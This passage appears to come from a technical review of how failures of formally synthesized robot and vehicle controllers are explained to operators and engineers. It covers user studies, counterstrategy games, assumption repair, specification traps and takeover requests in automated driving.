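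The closest evidence on temporal logic comes from *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, a follow-up to the LTL surveys. Greenman, Prasad and colleagues showed people a formula and a short run that violated it, and asked why the run violated it. For example, a run might violate $\mathbf{F}\,red$ because the red light never comes on. In one class of 18 students who could answer in their own words, 4% of the answers were wrong. The same students were wrong 16% of the time when they described what a formula meant, and 25% when they wrote one.

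An earlier class got 20% of the explanations wrong, and researchers at a symposium got 22% wrong. But the earlier class had to choose from fixed answers, more than one of which could reasonably apply, and the researchers' questions came from the same version of the test. All of these people had some background in temporal logic, and they were producing explanations, not receiving them. The results suggest that a single failure is easier to understand than a whole formula, but they don't show how well a nurse would understand one.

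Two kinds of study from outside temporal logic are closer to real use. Thielstrom and colleagues tested spoken failure explanations and found that people who heard a reason were better at choosing a remedy. The surveys about unsolvable plans mainly measured which answers people liked.

Some of the explanations described so far are harder to use than the kitchen sentence. Given a bare core, such as the one for the robot that has to get from the deck to the porch, readers have to search through possible runs for the events that cause the conflict. Participants in the STL experiments found this difficult.

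Operators also face the harder task again when the software proposes a repair. Suppose it offers to add the assumption that the person never enters the kitchen. Before agreeing, the operator has to think of every reason why somebody might go in. If people tend to approve whatever is proposed, they may also accept a repair as empty as the one that cut a car's required speed to −0.01 m/s. An operator may therefore learn from an explanation what went wrong and still make a bad decision about what to change.

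### What a decisive experiment would measure

A decisive experiment would give the same people both tasks. The participants could be nurses who supervise the hospital robot. In some trials, they would find it motionless in a corridor because its orders conflict, the person it follows has broken an assumption, or a bed is blocking a doorway that the map shows as open. The nurses would have to choose a remedy, such as lifting the ban on the kitchen, asking the person to come out, or moving the bed. In other trials, they would judge whether a set of orders could ever leave the robot stuck.

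Different groups would receive different messages about the same failures:

- "I cannot follow", with no reason.
- The conflicting formulas, or the assumption that failed.
- A literal translation of those formulas.
- A short reason written for a nurse.
- The same short reason, followed by the events that led to the failure.

The researchers would mainly measure whether the remedy each nurse chooses lets the robot meet its requirements, and how long the nurse takes to choose it. The nurses should also predict whether the robot would get stuck in a new situation, since they might pick the right remedy from a hint without understanding the cause. They should rate their confidence in each answer so that the researchers can compare confidence with accuracy. If scores varied as much as in the study by Hurley and colleagues, the researchers would need about 35 people per group to reliably detect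 a difference of 10 percentage points.

Some of the explanations should be false, for instance because the robot's map is out of date, and some of the proposed repairs should be bad. The researchers would have to score correct acceptances and correct rejections separately. Otherwise a nurse who agreed with everything could score well, as a participant who always answered "the blue team wins" would have in the capture-the-flag experiment. If the nurses followed false explanations as readily as true ones, their success with the true ones would show only that they do what the robot suggests.

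## How do explanations help engineers debug a system?

A nurse who finds the hospital robot stuck can only get it moving again, but an engineer can stop the problem from recurring by changing a requirement, adding an assumption, giving the robot a new sensor or ability, or correcting the model. A useful explanation shows the engineer which of these changes would work.

*Dynamics-Based Reactive Synthesis and Automated Revisions for High-Level Robot Control* (DeCastro, Ehlers and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a robot that must visit two rooms and avoid the door between them when it is closed. The engineer assumes that the door is open infinitely often. On a map, where the robot moves from room to room in single steps, this specification can be guaranteed. Once the analysis includes the robot's motion, it cannot, because a real robot has momentum and may not be able to stop if the door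 closes just ahead of it.

The right fix depends on whether the door can close while the robot is near it. If the door has a safety sensor that holds it open while something is near, the specification is only missing a true assumption. The revision that DeCastro and colleagues suggest, "The door must not close if within 1 meter of it", would add it. If anyone can push the door shut at any time, that assumption would be false. The engineer could then change the requirement to let the robot touch the closed door at low speed, or fit the door with a signal that warns the robot before it closes.

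The failure may also come from the model. The software divides the robot's positions into a grid, and when it can't determine which cell the robot will reach, it treats the outcome as the environment's choice. On a coarse grid, the failure may therefore depend on an overshoot that the real robot would never make, and a finer grid would remove the failure. DeCastro and colleagues warn that automatic revisions may not match what the user wanted, so their software summarizes each one in a simple statement for the user to judge.

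Fixing some failures takes two changes to the model. *Realizability Is Not Enough* (Conner, Luzier et al., 2026) describes a robot that carries butter and bread from a kitchen to a dining table. The simpler model has no doors, so a controller built from it would never open a closed fridge. The fuller model adds the doors and the robot's ability to open them, but synthesis took so long with it that the team could not repeat all its tests.

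### Playing against the counterstrategy

The engineer has to see how the failure happens before choosing a fix. A core alone does not show this, but Lignos and colleagues describe a game that does, in which the user plays the robot.

Besides the sensor readings, a counterstrategy as Raman and Kress-Gazit define it records the robot's legal replies in each state and the goal that the environment is blocking. A program can run the game from this table:

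1. It shows the sensor readings for the next step.
2. The engineer chooses where the robot goes and what it switches on or off.
3. If the move is legal, the game continues from the new state.
4. If the move is illegal, the program checks it against the rules and names the one it breaks.
5. If no legal move exists, the robot is in deadlock and the game ends.

Suppose the engineer plays the corridor robot, which has to keep its camera on and can reach its goal only through region r5. The "person" sensor comes on and stays on. The engineer moves through the first four rooms, but the program blocks the move into r5 and shows the rule "If you are sensing a person then do not r5". The engineer also can't jump straight to the goal, because the map doesn't allow it.

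If the engineer tries to switch the camera off, the program rejects that move too and cites the camera rule. The rejection is correct, but the camera has nothing to do with the conflict. The engineer can therefore mistake any rule that blocks a move for part of the problem, unless the program uses only the rules in the core. The corridor game also never ends, because the robot is in livelock. The program has to show the engineer which goal is out of reach, or the game will still look winnable.

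After a few rounds, the engineer knows that the failure depends on the sensor staying on forever. If people in the corridor always move on eventually, the engineer can add the assumption $\mathbf{G}\,\mathbf{F}\,\neg p$, where $p$ is "the robot senses a person". The robot can then wait beside r5 and cross when the sensor turns off. If the sensor is faulty and stays on, the same assumption would still make the specification achievable, but the robot would wait forever.

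### Assumptions that hold only on paper

Synthesis software doesn't check whether the assumptions it is given are true. *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation* uses a standard example, a controller for a pump in a coal mine. The pump must come on when the water is high and go off when there is methane, because running it in methane could cause an explosion. These requirements conflict if the water is high while methane is present, so the specification assumes that this never happens. The assumption makes the specification achievable, but a real mine could still have high water and methane at the same time.

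A subtler problem arises when a controller can violate an assumption it relies on. Conner and colleagues studied this in software that builds controllers from a robot's capabilities, such as moving, grabbing and placing. The controller starts a capability, which then signals completion or failure. If every attempt may fail, no controller can guarantee a delivery, so the engineer wants to assume that repeated attempts eventually succeed.

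Let $a$ mean that the capability is active and $c$ that it has completed. A first version of the assumption is

$$\mathbf{G}\,\mathbf{F}\,(a \rightarrow \mathbf{X}\,c).$$

The part in brackets is true whenever the capability is inactive. The delivery robot has to log each failure before it tries again, and the moving capability is inactive while it logs. The environment can therefore make every attempt fail without breaking the assumption, so the specification is unrealizable.

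The natural remedy is a flag, $w$, that comes on when the capability starts and stays on until it completes. The assumption becomes

$$\mathbf{G}\,\mathbf{F}\,(w \rightarrow \mathbf{X}\,c).$$

This makes the specification achievable, but the controller can now satisfy it by making the assumption false. If the controller never restarts a capability after a failed attempt, the flag stays on and the capability can never complete. The assumption is false from then on, so the controller no longer has to reach its goal.

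The synthesized controller for the delivery robot could enter a loop of three states in which it kept trying to place an item and never moved again. This behavior broke no safety rule and satisfied the specification.

### Two ways to detect the trap

Maoz and Ringert developed a check that is run on the specification before synthesis. It replaces all the requirements with an impossible goal, so the system can win the resulting game only by making an assumption fail. If the system can win from any state that the environment can reach, the specification is not "well-separated", which means a controller might be able to make its own assumptions fail.

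Conner and colleagues added an audit of the finished controller. The audit treats the controller as a graph of states and transitions and looks for loops from which no path leads to the goal. If it finds one, the software does not build the robot's program. The audit's running time grows in proportion to the size of the graph.

The team tested the delivery task with two ways of encoding the capabilities and 22 orderings of the variables, since the order can affect which controller the software finds. With the flag, the specification was achievable in all 44 trials, and the audit found a trap in every one. The controller with the three-state loop contained twelve traps. No other measurement clearly indicated a problem; peak memory use was within 6% of that of the working designs, and synthesis took 1.4 to 2 times as long.

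The check on the specification was less selective. Every design for the delivery task failed it except a trivial one in which the robot only moves, even though some of the designs had controllers that passed the audit. The cause was an assumption that the robot never carries two items. The check leaves out the robot's own rule against picking up a second item, so it reported that the robot could break the assumption. When the team rewrote this assumption and five similar ones to refer to the next step instead of the current one, five of the seven designs they retested passed the check. The other two, the designs with the flag, still failed both the check and the audit.

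The check can also correctly warn about a specification whose controller works. For a coffee machine and a river-crossing puzzle, it warned about specifications that used the flag, but their controllers passed the audit and ran. An engineer can therefore use the check to find which assumption to examine, and the audit to find out whether a particular controller has a trap.

Conner and colleagues tested a repair that required the controller to keep trying, but the controller's behaviour, including the trap, did not change. The new requirement also stops applying once the assumption fails, so the controller does not have to meet it.

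Changing the goal worked better. In this version, the robot must infinitely often either reach its goal or see an attempt fail. This requires no fairness assumption that the controller could break. Without the flag, this was the only design that produced working controllers with both encodings in all six comparisons. But the guarantee is weaker, because the robot is only certain to finish the delivery if failures eventually stop. If they go on forever, it may never deliver anything. The audit doesn't ensure delivery either, because a controller can pass it and still stay forever in a loop that has an exit.

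### Learning from a recorded failure

An assumption may turn out to be false only after the system is in service. *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation* starts from an achievable specification, with assumptions $\Psi$ and requirements $G$, and a recorded run that breaks $\Psi$. The task is to find new assumptions $\Psi'$ and requirements $G'$ that meet four conditions:

- The recorded run satisfies $\Psi'$.
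- $\Psi'$ allows everything that $\Psi$ allowed.
- $G'$ is no stricter than $G$.
- The new specification is achievable.

Deleting everything would meet these conditions, so the paper also ranks the solutions. Those with the strongest requirements come first, and ties are broken by the strongest assumptions. This is the reverse of the usual search for the weakest assumption. The paper's reason is that one run reveals only one way in which the world differs from the model. If the software weakens an assumption much further than that run requires, a second run may force it to weaken the assumption again in another direction. It might then have to give up a requirement that a smaller first change would have saved.

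The method weakens a rule of the form "whenever P, then Q" by adding a condition to P, adding an alternative to Q, or changing "then Q" to "then eventually Q". It first weakens the assumption that the run violated. If the resulting specification is unachievable, it takes a counterstrategy, extracts a short run that violates the requirements, and weakens the requirements until they allow that run. It repeats this until the specification is achievable. The search follows many branches, and at the end the software merges the best solutions into one if it can.

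One test case is a device that shares a data channel between two users and must not grant access while it is inactive. The specification assumes that the device is always active, but in the recorded run it is not. An earlier method by Buckworth and colleagues dropped both this assumption and the rule against granting access while inactive. The new method keeps all the requirements and assumes instead that the device becomes active again and again, and that it is inactive only when there are no requests or grants. The second part may well be false too, since nothing in the run suggests that users will only request access while the device is active, so an engineer who prefers strong assumptions will probably have to repeat the process.

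In all five test cases, the solution ranked above those from a simpler method that deletes whole rules. The simpler method had to delete requirements in three of the five. The search examined between 12 and 4,571 candidate specifications, with the most for the mine pump, which has only three on-off variables. The paper concludes that the method is too slow to use while a system runs, and suggests preparing for likely failures in advance.

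### The repaired mine pump

The mine pump also shows why an engineer should read a repair before accepting it. In the recorded run, the water is high and there is methane, while the pump is off. The software replaces the old assumption with a weaker one, that high water and methane do not occur together while the pump is on. The original methane rule turns the pump off one step after methane appears. The software adds an exception that lets the pump run if there is both methane and high water at that next step.

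Suppose both conditions occur while the pump is off. The water rule requires the pump to be on at the next step, but the methane rule requires it to be off unless both conditions continue. If the methane clears, the controller cannot satisfy both rules. It can avoid this conflict only by switching the pump on as soon as both conditions occur together, which breaks the new assumption and releases the controller from its requirements. The repaired specification is therefore achievable only because the controller can run the pump in methane.

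According to the paper, this repair preserves every requirement, because the exception matters only in a situation that the new assumption excludes. The paper also presents the single solution as an advantage, since nobody has to choose between alternatives. But engineers need to make that choice more than any other. The paper describes a safer repair, in which the pump must come on only if the water is high and there is no methane. Choosing it requires knowing that an explosion is worse than a flood, which the formulas do not express. A well-separation check should flag the published repair, since the environment has no legal move once the pump is on in those conditions.

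### Crashes with no rules to inspect

These methods need a specification that the controller was built to meet. A car steered by a neural network may have none, so an engineer has to study its behavior by changing the situation and running the car again. In *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems*, Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues (2026) do this with simulated crashes on a track full of obstacles. An engineer might ask how to make a crash happen again or how to prevent it, and they treat these as separate questions.

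A sufficient explanation is a minimal set of obstacles that causes the same crash on an otherwise empty track. A necessary explanation is a minimal set of obstacles whose removal from the full scene changes the outcome.

In one scene, the car hits obstacle 6. Obstacles 3, 5 and 6 are enough to reproduce the crash, and so are 1, 5 and 6. Removing only obstacle 3 doesn't prevent the crash, because the second set remains. Removing both 1 and 3 does prevent it, although those two obstacles would not cause this crash by themselves. Removing obstacle 6 would also prevent it, but the engineer learns little from that.

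This resembles a repair that has to break every core. But unlike adding a requirement, adding an obstacle can remove the problem, because it can make the car steer away from a crash. The engineer therefore can't derive one kind of explanation from the other, and the software has to test each removal in the simulator.

To limit the number of tests, the software first tries 50 random removals and records which ones change the outcome. It gives each obstacle a score of $1/n$, where $n$ is the size of the smallest successful removal that includes it. For example, an obstacle scores 1/2 if that removal is a pair. The software then removes obstacles in order of score until the outcome changes, and looks for the smallest subset of them whose removal still changes it.

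Yaacov and colleagues tested this on 15 track designs in two driving simulators, with 15 to 19 obstacles and 100 crashes per design. They did not allow the software to remove the obstacle that the car hit. Trying sets in order of size took an average of 159 to 3,169 simulations, depending on the track and the number of obstacles. The guided search took 5% to 78% fewer simulations across all 75 combinations of track and obstacle count.

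They also used the explanations to find a similar scene in which the car avoids the crash, by moving only the obstacles in a necessary explanation. With 400 simulations, this always worked in the simpler simulator. Moving obstacles at random also always worked, but the explanations led to scenes closer to the original. These scenes were also closer than those from DeCaF, an existing method that learns from passing and failing runs, in 74 of the 75 combinations. In the more realistic simulator, using the explanations also succeeded more often than both alternatives.

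"Avoids the crash" may mean only that the car misses obstacle 6 and hits another one, because the software records which obstacle the car hits and counts any different result as a change. The explanation also describes the scene, not the fault in the network. Engineers can't clear obstacles from real roads, but they can use a sufficient explanation to generate more crashes of the same kind, then test whether a retrained network still causes them.

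### Do engineers work faster with these tools?

The strongest case for a benefit is the audit, which finds traps in a controller. Conner and colleagues wrote it after they inspected an early controller by hand and found the problem. Their largest controller has 677 states, which would take a person a long time to check. But they measured only synthesis time, controller size and audit results, not how much work the audit saves. Their drone flights also only demonstrate that the program runs as intended on real hardware. When the drone lost its position tracking, the controller followed the branch that the audit had checked.

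Yaacov and colleagues counted simulations and had no human participants. The work on adapting specifications evaluated its solutions using its own ranking, but the mine pump example shows that a highly ranked repair can still be unsafe.

There is little evidence from studies with people. Amitai and colleagues had students look for a car's hidden fault, but the study was too small to be conclusive. In the study by Hurley and colleagues, drawing routes by hand did not significantly improve accuracy. That result may not apply to the counterstrategy game, because their participants had to find a failing run themselves, while the game plays one for the engineer. A direct test could use the 40 faulty specifications that students wrote for Lego robots, with one group of engineers repairing them from the core alone and another from the core and the game.

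## What should an operator be told while the system is running?

When a car can no longer rely on one of its assumptions, the driver may have only a few seconds to respond, whereas an engineer debugging a specification has longer. The driver can take control, let the car continue in some limited way, or do nothing. A message helps only if it makes that choice easier and arrives in time for the driver to act on it.

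Before an operator can respond to a failed assumption, a monitor must detect the failure, software must determine whether a person needs to act, and a message must reach that person. Li and colleagues designed their mined assumptions for this purpose.

### An advisory controller between the car and the driver

Their system consists of an automatic controller, a human driver and an advisory controller. The automatic controller drives, but the driver can override its commands at any time, for example by pressing a pedal. The advisory controller only sets a signal, $auto$, which is true while the automatic controller may drive and turns false when the driver has to take over.

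Li and colleagues derived four criteria for such a system from a 2013 policy statement by the US road safety agency NHTSA. The statement describes cars that drive themselves in certain conditions and rely on the driver as a backup.

- **Monitoring:** the advisory controller bases its decision on what has happened so far, up to the environment's latest move, and not on predictions.
- **Minimally intervening:** it keeps down a cost that combines the probability of calling the driver with the burden of having a human drive.
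- **Prescient:** $auto$ turns false at least $T$ steps before any unsafe state. $T$ is the human's response time, measured in steps, and can differ between drivers.
- **Conditionally correct:** while $auto$ is true, the automatic controller operates correctly. After $auto$ turns false, it stays safe for another $T-1$ steps, and the driver is assumed to take over during or after that time.

The advisory controller is a simple monitor that checks the mined clauses, which come from the minimum cut through the counterstrategy. Li and colleagues give a proof sketch that the result meets all four criteria, provided that every dangerous state is at least $T$ steps from the start. They also suggest that, to let the driver hand control back, the advisory controller could keep monitoring and signal when the car reaches a state from which the automatic controller can guarantee its requirements again.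 The design does not cover what happens if the driver does not respond.

The paper's only driving result is the car-following example with $T = 1$, in which the driver gets at least one step's notice before car A might lose sight of car B. Li and colleagues did not measure how often the alert would sound in traffic, and no human drivers took part.

One step's notice gives the driver little warning. With $T = 1$, the fourth criterion covers $T-1 = 0$ further steps, so it guarantees safety only at the moment of the alert. Li and colleagues cite reaction times of 1 to 2.5 seconds, so a step would have to last at least 2.5 seconds to give the slowest drivers time to react. Two steps' notice would not work here either, because car C starts one move away from threatening car A's view, which breaks the condition that danger is at least $T$ steps away. The driver would have to be in control from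 the beginning.

### More notice means more false alarms

A simple calculation shows what a longer $T$ costs. Suppose the environment has three equally likely moves at each step, and only one of them leads towards a failure. With $T = 1$, the alert can wait for the last bad move, after which the failure is certain unless somebody acts. With $T = 2$, the environment still has to make one more bad move after the alert, which happens a third of the time. In general, the share of alerts that a failure would have followed is

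$$\left(\tfrac{1}{3}\right)^{T-1}.$$

For $T = 4$ this is 1 in 27, so the driver would take over needlessly 26 times for every failure avoided. Real drivers don't choose their moves at random, and a car that has begun to pull out will probably continue, so the true figures should be better. Even so, a driver who has answered many needless alerts may ignore the next one.

Too little notice is also dangerous. *Why Do I Have to Take Over Control?* (Wiehr, Hirsch and colleagues, 2021) summarizes earlier research on takeovers. In a review of 25 studies of urgent situations, drivers had an average of 6.4 seconds to take over and reacted after about 3 seconds. In another study, drivers who had 5 seconds reacted faster than those who had 7 but handled the takeover worse. In a third, drivers needed around 40 seconds to regain stable control.

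Experiments often give drivers about 7 seconds to take over. In *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025), for example, the request comes 7 seconds before a collision at 100 km/h, about 190 metres from the obstacle. If a step lasts one second, $T = 7$, and in the calculation above a failure would follow only 1 alert in 729. An advisory controller with that much lead time needs either a good model of what other drivers are likely to do or a first response that is less demanding than a full takeover.

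### Keeping a smaller promise

*Recognising Assumption Violations in Autonomous Systems Verification* (Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues, 2018) lists three ways to respond when an assumption is violated while the system is in service: give control to a human, switch to a failsafe system, or reassess whether the system is still safe.

Their own example shows why a handover can be useless. They verified a cruise control program on the assumptions that the driver never accelerates when it is unsafe and never brakes and accelerates at the same time. For an earlier version of the program, such assumptions cut the number of states to check from 949 to 355 and the time from 20 minutes to under 5. But in a simulator, accelerating in unsafe conditions could cause a crash. The monitor logged the broken assumption as it happened, so it gave no advance warning, and the driver who had broken it was already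 in control. Asking that driver to take over would not help, but a message such as "Too close to accelerate" might.

A system can also continue in a degraded mode with weaker guarantees. *INPROVF* (Meng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) mentions earlier controllers that keep their safety rules while an assumption is temporarily false. Others tolerate a fixed number of violations in a row, as long as a normal period follows. Suppose the hospital robot's specification assumes that the person never enters the kitchen, but the person does. The robot can still obey the ban on entering the kitchen and suspend the order to follow the person. The person needs to know which guarantee still holds, which one does not, and when normal service will return. The robot could say, "I'll wait outside the kitchen and follow you when you come out."

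Some problems arise in the system itself. In *Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems*, Fisher, Collins and colleagues propose that a robot check whether it is still operating within the limits its regulator approved. If a sensor that should report 20 times a second reports only 10 times, the software can notify the operator, change the mission, ignore the sensor or rely on other sensors. A sensor that reports on time but gives wrong values is harder to detect.

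Fisher and colleagues also describe a scale of autonomy, widely used in aerospace, that can help designers decide what to put in a message. At one level, the system acts only if the human consents. At the next, it acts unless the human objects, and above that it acts and informs the human. A request for consent should give the reason for the action and the alternatives. If silence counts as agreement, the operator also needs to know how long they have to object. A report on a completed action can usually wait until the operator is less busy.

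### Repairing the controller on the spot

Unlike a degraded mode, which gives up part of the task, a repair tries to save all of it. In an example from Meng and colleagues, a factory robot carries a cup between a loading table and an assembly table. The robot may not bring an empty cup into the area around the assembly table, and its specification assumes that the cup becomes full or empty only while on a table. But the full cup becomes empty halfway to the assembly table. The robot's current movement ends in the forbidden area, and it has no movement for turning back from the halfway point.

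INPROVF looks for the missing movement:

1. Before the robot starts work, a language model translates the formal model of the workspace and the controller's behaviour into English.
2. After the violation, the model receives this description, the task and the violated assumption, and proposes new movements.
3. Other software relaxes the assumption to allow what happened, adds the proposed movements and checks whether the specification is achievable.
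4. If it is not, the software analyses the counterstrategy and tells the language model which rule a movement broke or which goal is still out of reach. The model then tries again, with a limit of five rounds.

For the cup, the answer is for the robot to move back towards the loading table, where it can put the cup down and wait for someone to fill it.

Meng and colleagues tested 12 violations three times each, using OpenAI's o1-preview, a language model from 2024. The method repaired the violation in 35 of the 36 runs (97%). It succeeded in 20 runs without the English translation and 26 without the feedback. Repairs in the smallest workspace took 92 seconds on average, compared with 144 for the group's earlier method, which used no language model. That earlier method always exceeded the 50-minute limit in the larger workspaces. When the team removed the limit for one case, it ran for more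 than five hours, then ran out of memory and crashed.

A system needs a safe way to wait before it can use this kind of repair. A robot holding a cup can wait 92 seconds, but a car on a motorway can't. The achievability check stops the robot from using a proposal that fails on the model, but it doesn't test whether the robot can physically make the new movement or whether the violation is real. If a faulty sensor had reported a full cup as empty, the robot would take it back.

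Meng and colleagues had no human operators in their tests, and their feedback sentences are meant for the language model. One of these sentences names a "hard constraint" followed by part of a formula. An operator who sees the robot turn round needs something more like "The cup is empty, so I'm taking it back."

### When the machine and its supervisor expect different things

An autonomous system sometimes surprises its operator even when it does what its designers intended. *Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems Interacting With Human Operators* (Feng, Wiltsche and colleagues, 2015) describes an incident in which the operator of a Global Hawk, a large military drone, ordered it to taxi at 6 knots. Its automated mission planning instead accelerated it to 155 knots, and it ran off the runway.

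Alkhiyami, Martino and Fey (2026), in *Automated Self-Explanation of Expected versus Perceived Behavior for Interacting Digital Systems*, compute explanations for this kind of mismatch. In one example, a traffic controller orders a self-driving car to proceed, but the car stops. The traffic controller's model of the car has only three states: "stop", "slow" and "proceed". The car's model of itself has nine states and includes conditions that the traffic controller does not know about, such as whether a pedestrian is present.

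Let $M$ stand for both models over $k$ steps, $\Gamma_A$ for what the traffic controller assumes, $\Gamma_C$ for the expected link between its orders and the car's behaviour, and $\Gamma_E$ for the car's own assumptions. An explanation is a smallest set $E \subseteq \Gamma_E$ for which

$$M \land \Gamma_A \land \Gamma_C \land (\Gamma_E \setminus E)$$

has a solution. In other words, the car would have done what the traffic controller expected if the statements in $E$ had not applied.

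The software uses a solver to find a core, removes the car's assumption with the highest weight, and repeats this until the conflict is gone. In the example, the core has four members: the order to proceed, the expectation that the car obeys, the detection of a pedestrian, and the rule that cars stop for pedestrians. The first two are fixed, and the detection has a higher weight than the rule, so the software removes the detection and explains that there is a pedestrian. Removing the rule would also break the core, but "I stopped because I have to stop for pedestrians" would not tell the traffic controller that a pedestrian was there. Facts about the current situation therefore have to get higher weights than permanent rules.

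With ten cars, the calculation took 0.6 seconds. For a wind turbine, it took 0.2 seconds with a model of 10 states, but 72 seconds with 31 states and a longer sequence of steps. Alkhiyami and colleagues consider solving such problems in real time infeasible. They plan to store explanations in advance for problems they expect.

Explanations written in advance would suit the advisory controller. Its assumption is a fixed list of clauses, so engineers could write a sentence for each one, check it and test it on drivers before the system is used. When a clause fails, the car would only have to look up the sentence and fill in details such as "on your right". However, engineers can't prepare sentences for problems they didn't expect.

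### What helps people fix a stuck robot

Alkhiyami and colleagues did not test their explanations on people, but two experiments with a simulated household robot suggest what a stored sentence should contain. In the first, Das, Banerjee and Chernova (*Explainable AI for System Failures*, 2020) showed 45 people 12 videos of a robot failing to move an object from a table to a kitchen counter. After each video, participants named the action that had failed and chose a remedy. One group got no explanation. A second was told only which action had failed, for example that the robot could not detect the object. A third was also told why, for example that something was hiding the object.

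People who were told the reason chose the right remedy significantly more often than either other group. Both kinds of explanation made people more confident that they knew which action had failed. But only the explanation that included the reason made finding a remedy feel significantly easier than having no explanation.

The follow-up, *Explainable AI for Robot Failures* (Das, Banerjee and Chernova, 2021), added the robot's last completed step to the explanation. A full explanation might say that the robot finished scanning the objects in front of it but could not find the right one because it was hidden from view. The analysis covered 70 people in five groups and left out ten others who had answered everything correctly before seeing any explanation. Each person judged six failures without help and then twelve more. Everyone except the comparison group received explanations for those twelve.

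Explanations that gave both the reason and the last completed step worked best overall, particularly for faults that people could not see in the video. The effects were clear for identifying the cause but weaker for choosing a remedy. For remedies, the overall effect of including the reason fell short of significance, and including the last step had no significant overall effect ($p = 0.25$), although each did significantly better than no explanation. Choosing a remedy is the more informative measure, because someone who has just read that the object is hidden from view hardly has to work out the cause.

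A final test with 41 people compared handwritten explanations, explanations from a neural network, and no explanation. People given handwritten explanations chose remedies significantly better than people given none ($p = 0.038$). The improvement with the network's explanations fell just short of significance ($p = 0.060$). Das and colleagues call the two kinds of explanation equally effective because they found no significant difference between them, but with 12 to 15 people in each group, the test could easily have missed a real difference.

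In tests in a new setting, the network's explanations were correct 82% of the time on average. It sometimes confused "too far away" with "too close to other objects", which call for different remedies. The network from the 2020 paper described a robot with faulty motors as moving normally in about 20% of cases, which would give an operator who believed it no reason to step in.

### Explaining a request to take over

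Participants in the robot experiments did not have to act while anything was moving. Wiehr and colleagues put 23 people in a driving simulator, where they played a game on a tablet while the car drove itself towards roadworks and another vehicle behaved dangerously. A beep 15 seconds before the roadworks told them to take over. Everyone tried four versions:

| Version | 30 seconds before | 15 seconds before | Mean rank (1 is best) | Felt time pressure (20-point scale) |
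|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beep only | Nothing | Beep | 3.61 | 6.57 |
| Explanation | Nothing | Beep, then the reason | 2.83 | 5.53 |
| Advance notice | General warning | Beep | 1.87 | 2.48 |
| Both | Warning with the reason | Beep | 1.70 | 5.35 |

Thirteen people ranked the early warning with a reason first, but it did not do significantly better than the early warning alone. On average, people also felt more than twice as much time pressure when the early warning included the reason. Eight complained that this version took too long or told them too much. When the reason came after the beep, one person forgot to take over because the explanation was distracting.

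The wording was probably part of the problem. In English, one of the explanations is 35 words long and takes about 14 seconds to say at 150 words a minute, which leaves only one of the 15 seconds after the beep. The instruction to take over comes last, after a guess that the other driver "may be ill or drunk", which the car cannot determine. "Take over before the roadworks. The red car ahead keeps changing lanes" would take 5 seconds and put the instruction first.

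The results come from rankings, interviews and questionnaires, and don't include how well people drove. The team also fell short of its target of 48 participants because the university closed during the pandemic. A system can give 30 seconds' notice of roadworks marked on a map but, as Wiehr and colleagues point out, not of a nearby driver who suddenly runs a red light.

Trust did not differ significantly between the four versions. In a separate simulator experiment with 40 people, half received the reason for each of three takeover requests. They felt they understood the system better, but the explanations did not increase their trust or acceptance, and their trust fell after a takeover caused by roadworks.

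An experiment that does measure driving suggests a different benefit. *Effect of Explanatory Interfaces on Safety and Trust* (2026) compared a basic display with an explanatory one among 64 people in a simulator. The explanations did not significantly shorten takeover time, whether the takeover was planned ($p = 0.295$) or unplanned ($p = 0.340$). But with explanations, steering deviated 58% less and sideways speed 46% less. Knowing the reason for a takeover may help drivers decide what to do next, even though it may not help them take over sooner.

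*Investigating the Design of Information Presentation in Take-Over Requests in Automated Vehicles* (Colley, Gruler and colleagues, 2021) tested eight ways of presenting information, and a version with none, on 225 people online. Abstract information improved people's subjective ratings but not their measured awareness of the situation.

### Operators who are tired or busy

A message that suits an alert driver can overload a busy one. *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025) found that a driver's awareness of the situation and spare mental capacity affect takeover performance in distinct, complementary ways. A long explanation might improve the driver's awareness but use up their spare mental capacity.

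Feng and colleagues include the operator's condition in the model from which they synthesize a controller. A drone flies between six points, and an operator steers its camera. If a picture is poor, the drone circles and the operator tries again. With a low workload, the probability of a good picture on the $k$th task is

$$p(k) = \begin{cases} p_0 & \text{if } k < K \\ f\,p_0 & \text{if } k \ge K, \end{cases}$$

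where $K$ is the number of tasks after which the operator tires and $f$ is the fraction of accuracy that remains. The formula for a high workload is the same but with a lower $p_0$.

In one setting, $p_0$ is 0.9 or 0.8 depending on workload, $K$ is 10 and $f$ is 0.7. If both workloads are equally likely at each attempt, a fresh operator needs about 1.2 attempts per picture and a tired one about 1.7. Feng and colleagues state that these parameter values are fictional, so the results demonstrate what the method can do but don't measure how real operators perform. An advisory controller could use a similar model to give a tired driver a larger $T$, but that driver would also get more false alarms.

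The model also produces information that an operator could act on. For a mission to three of the points, the drone can finish in about 400 time units if it enters dangerous areas 0.75 times on average. To avoid them entirely, it needs at least 1,040. The software can calculate this trade-off before the flight, but only the operator can decide whether avoiding the danger is worth the extra time.

### What the rules require

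Regulators have so far paid more attention to warning the driver than to explaining why. In the statement that Li and colleagues used, NHTSA asks for a "sufficiently comfortable transition time" but gives no number. UN Regulation No. 157, adopted in 2020 for cars that keep their lane automatically, is more specific. If the driver doesn't respond to a request to take over, the car must bring itself to a safe stop, normally no sooner than 10 seconds after the request began. The request must clearly tell the driver to take the wheel, but explanatory text is optional.

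A remote supervisor cannot look out of the vehicle's windscreen, so a request without an explanation is even less useful. According to Feng and colleagues, the US Federal Aviation Administration wants drone operators' displays to show the state of the drone and the air traffic nearby, in a form people can take in. Germany's Road Traffic Act, as amended in 2021, covers driverless vehicles that can continue only by breaking a traffic rule, for example by crossing a solid line to pass a broken-down lorry. The vehicle must put itself in a safe state, suggest possible manoeuvres to its remote supervisor, and send the data the supervisor needs to decide whether to approve one.
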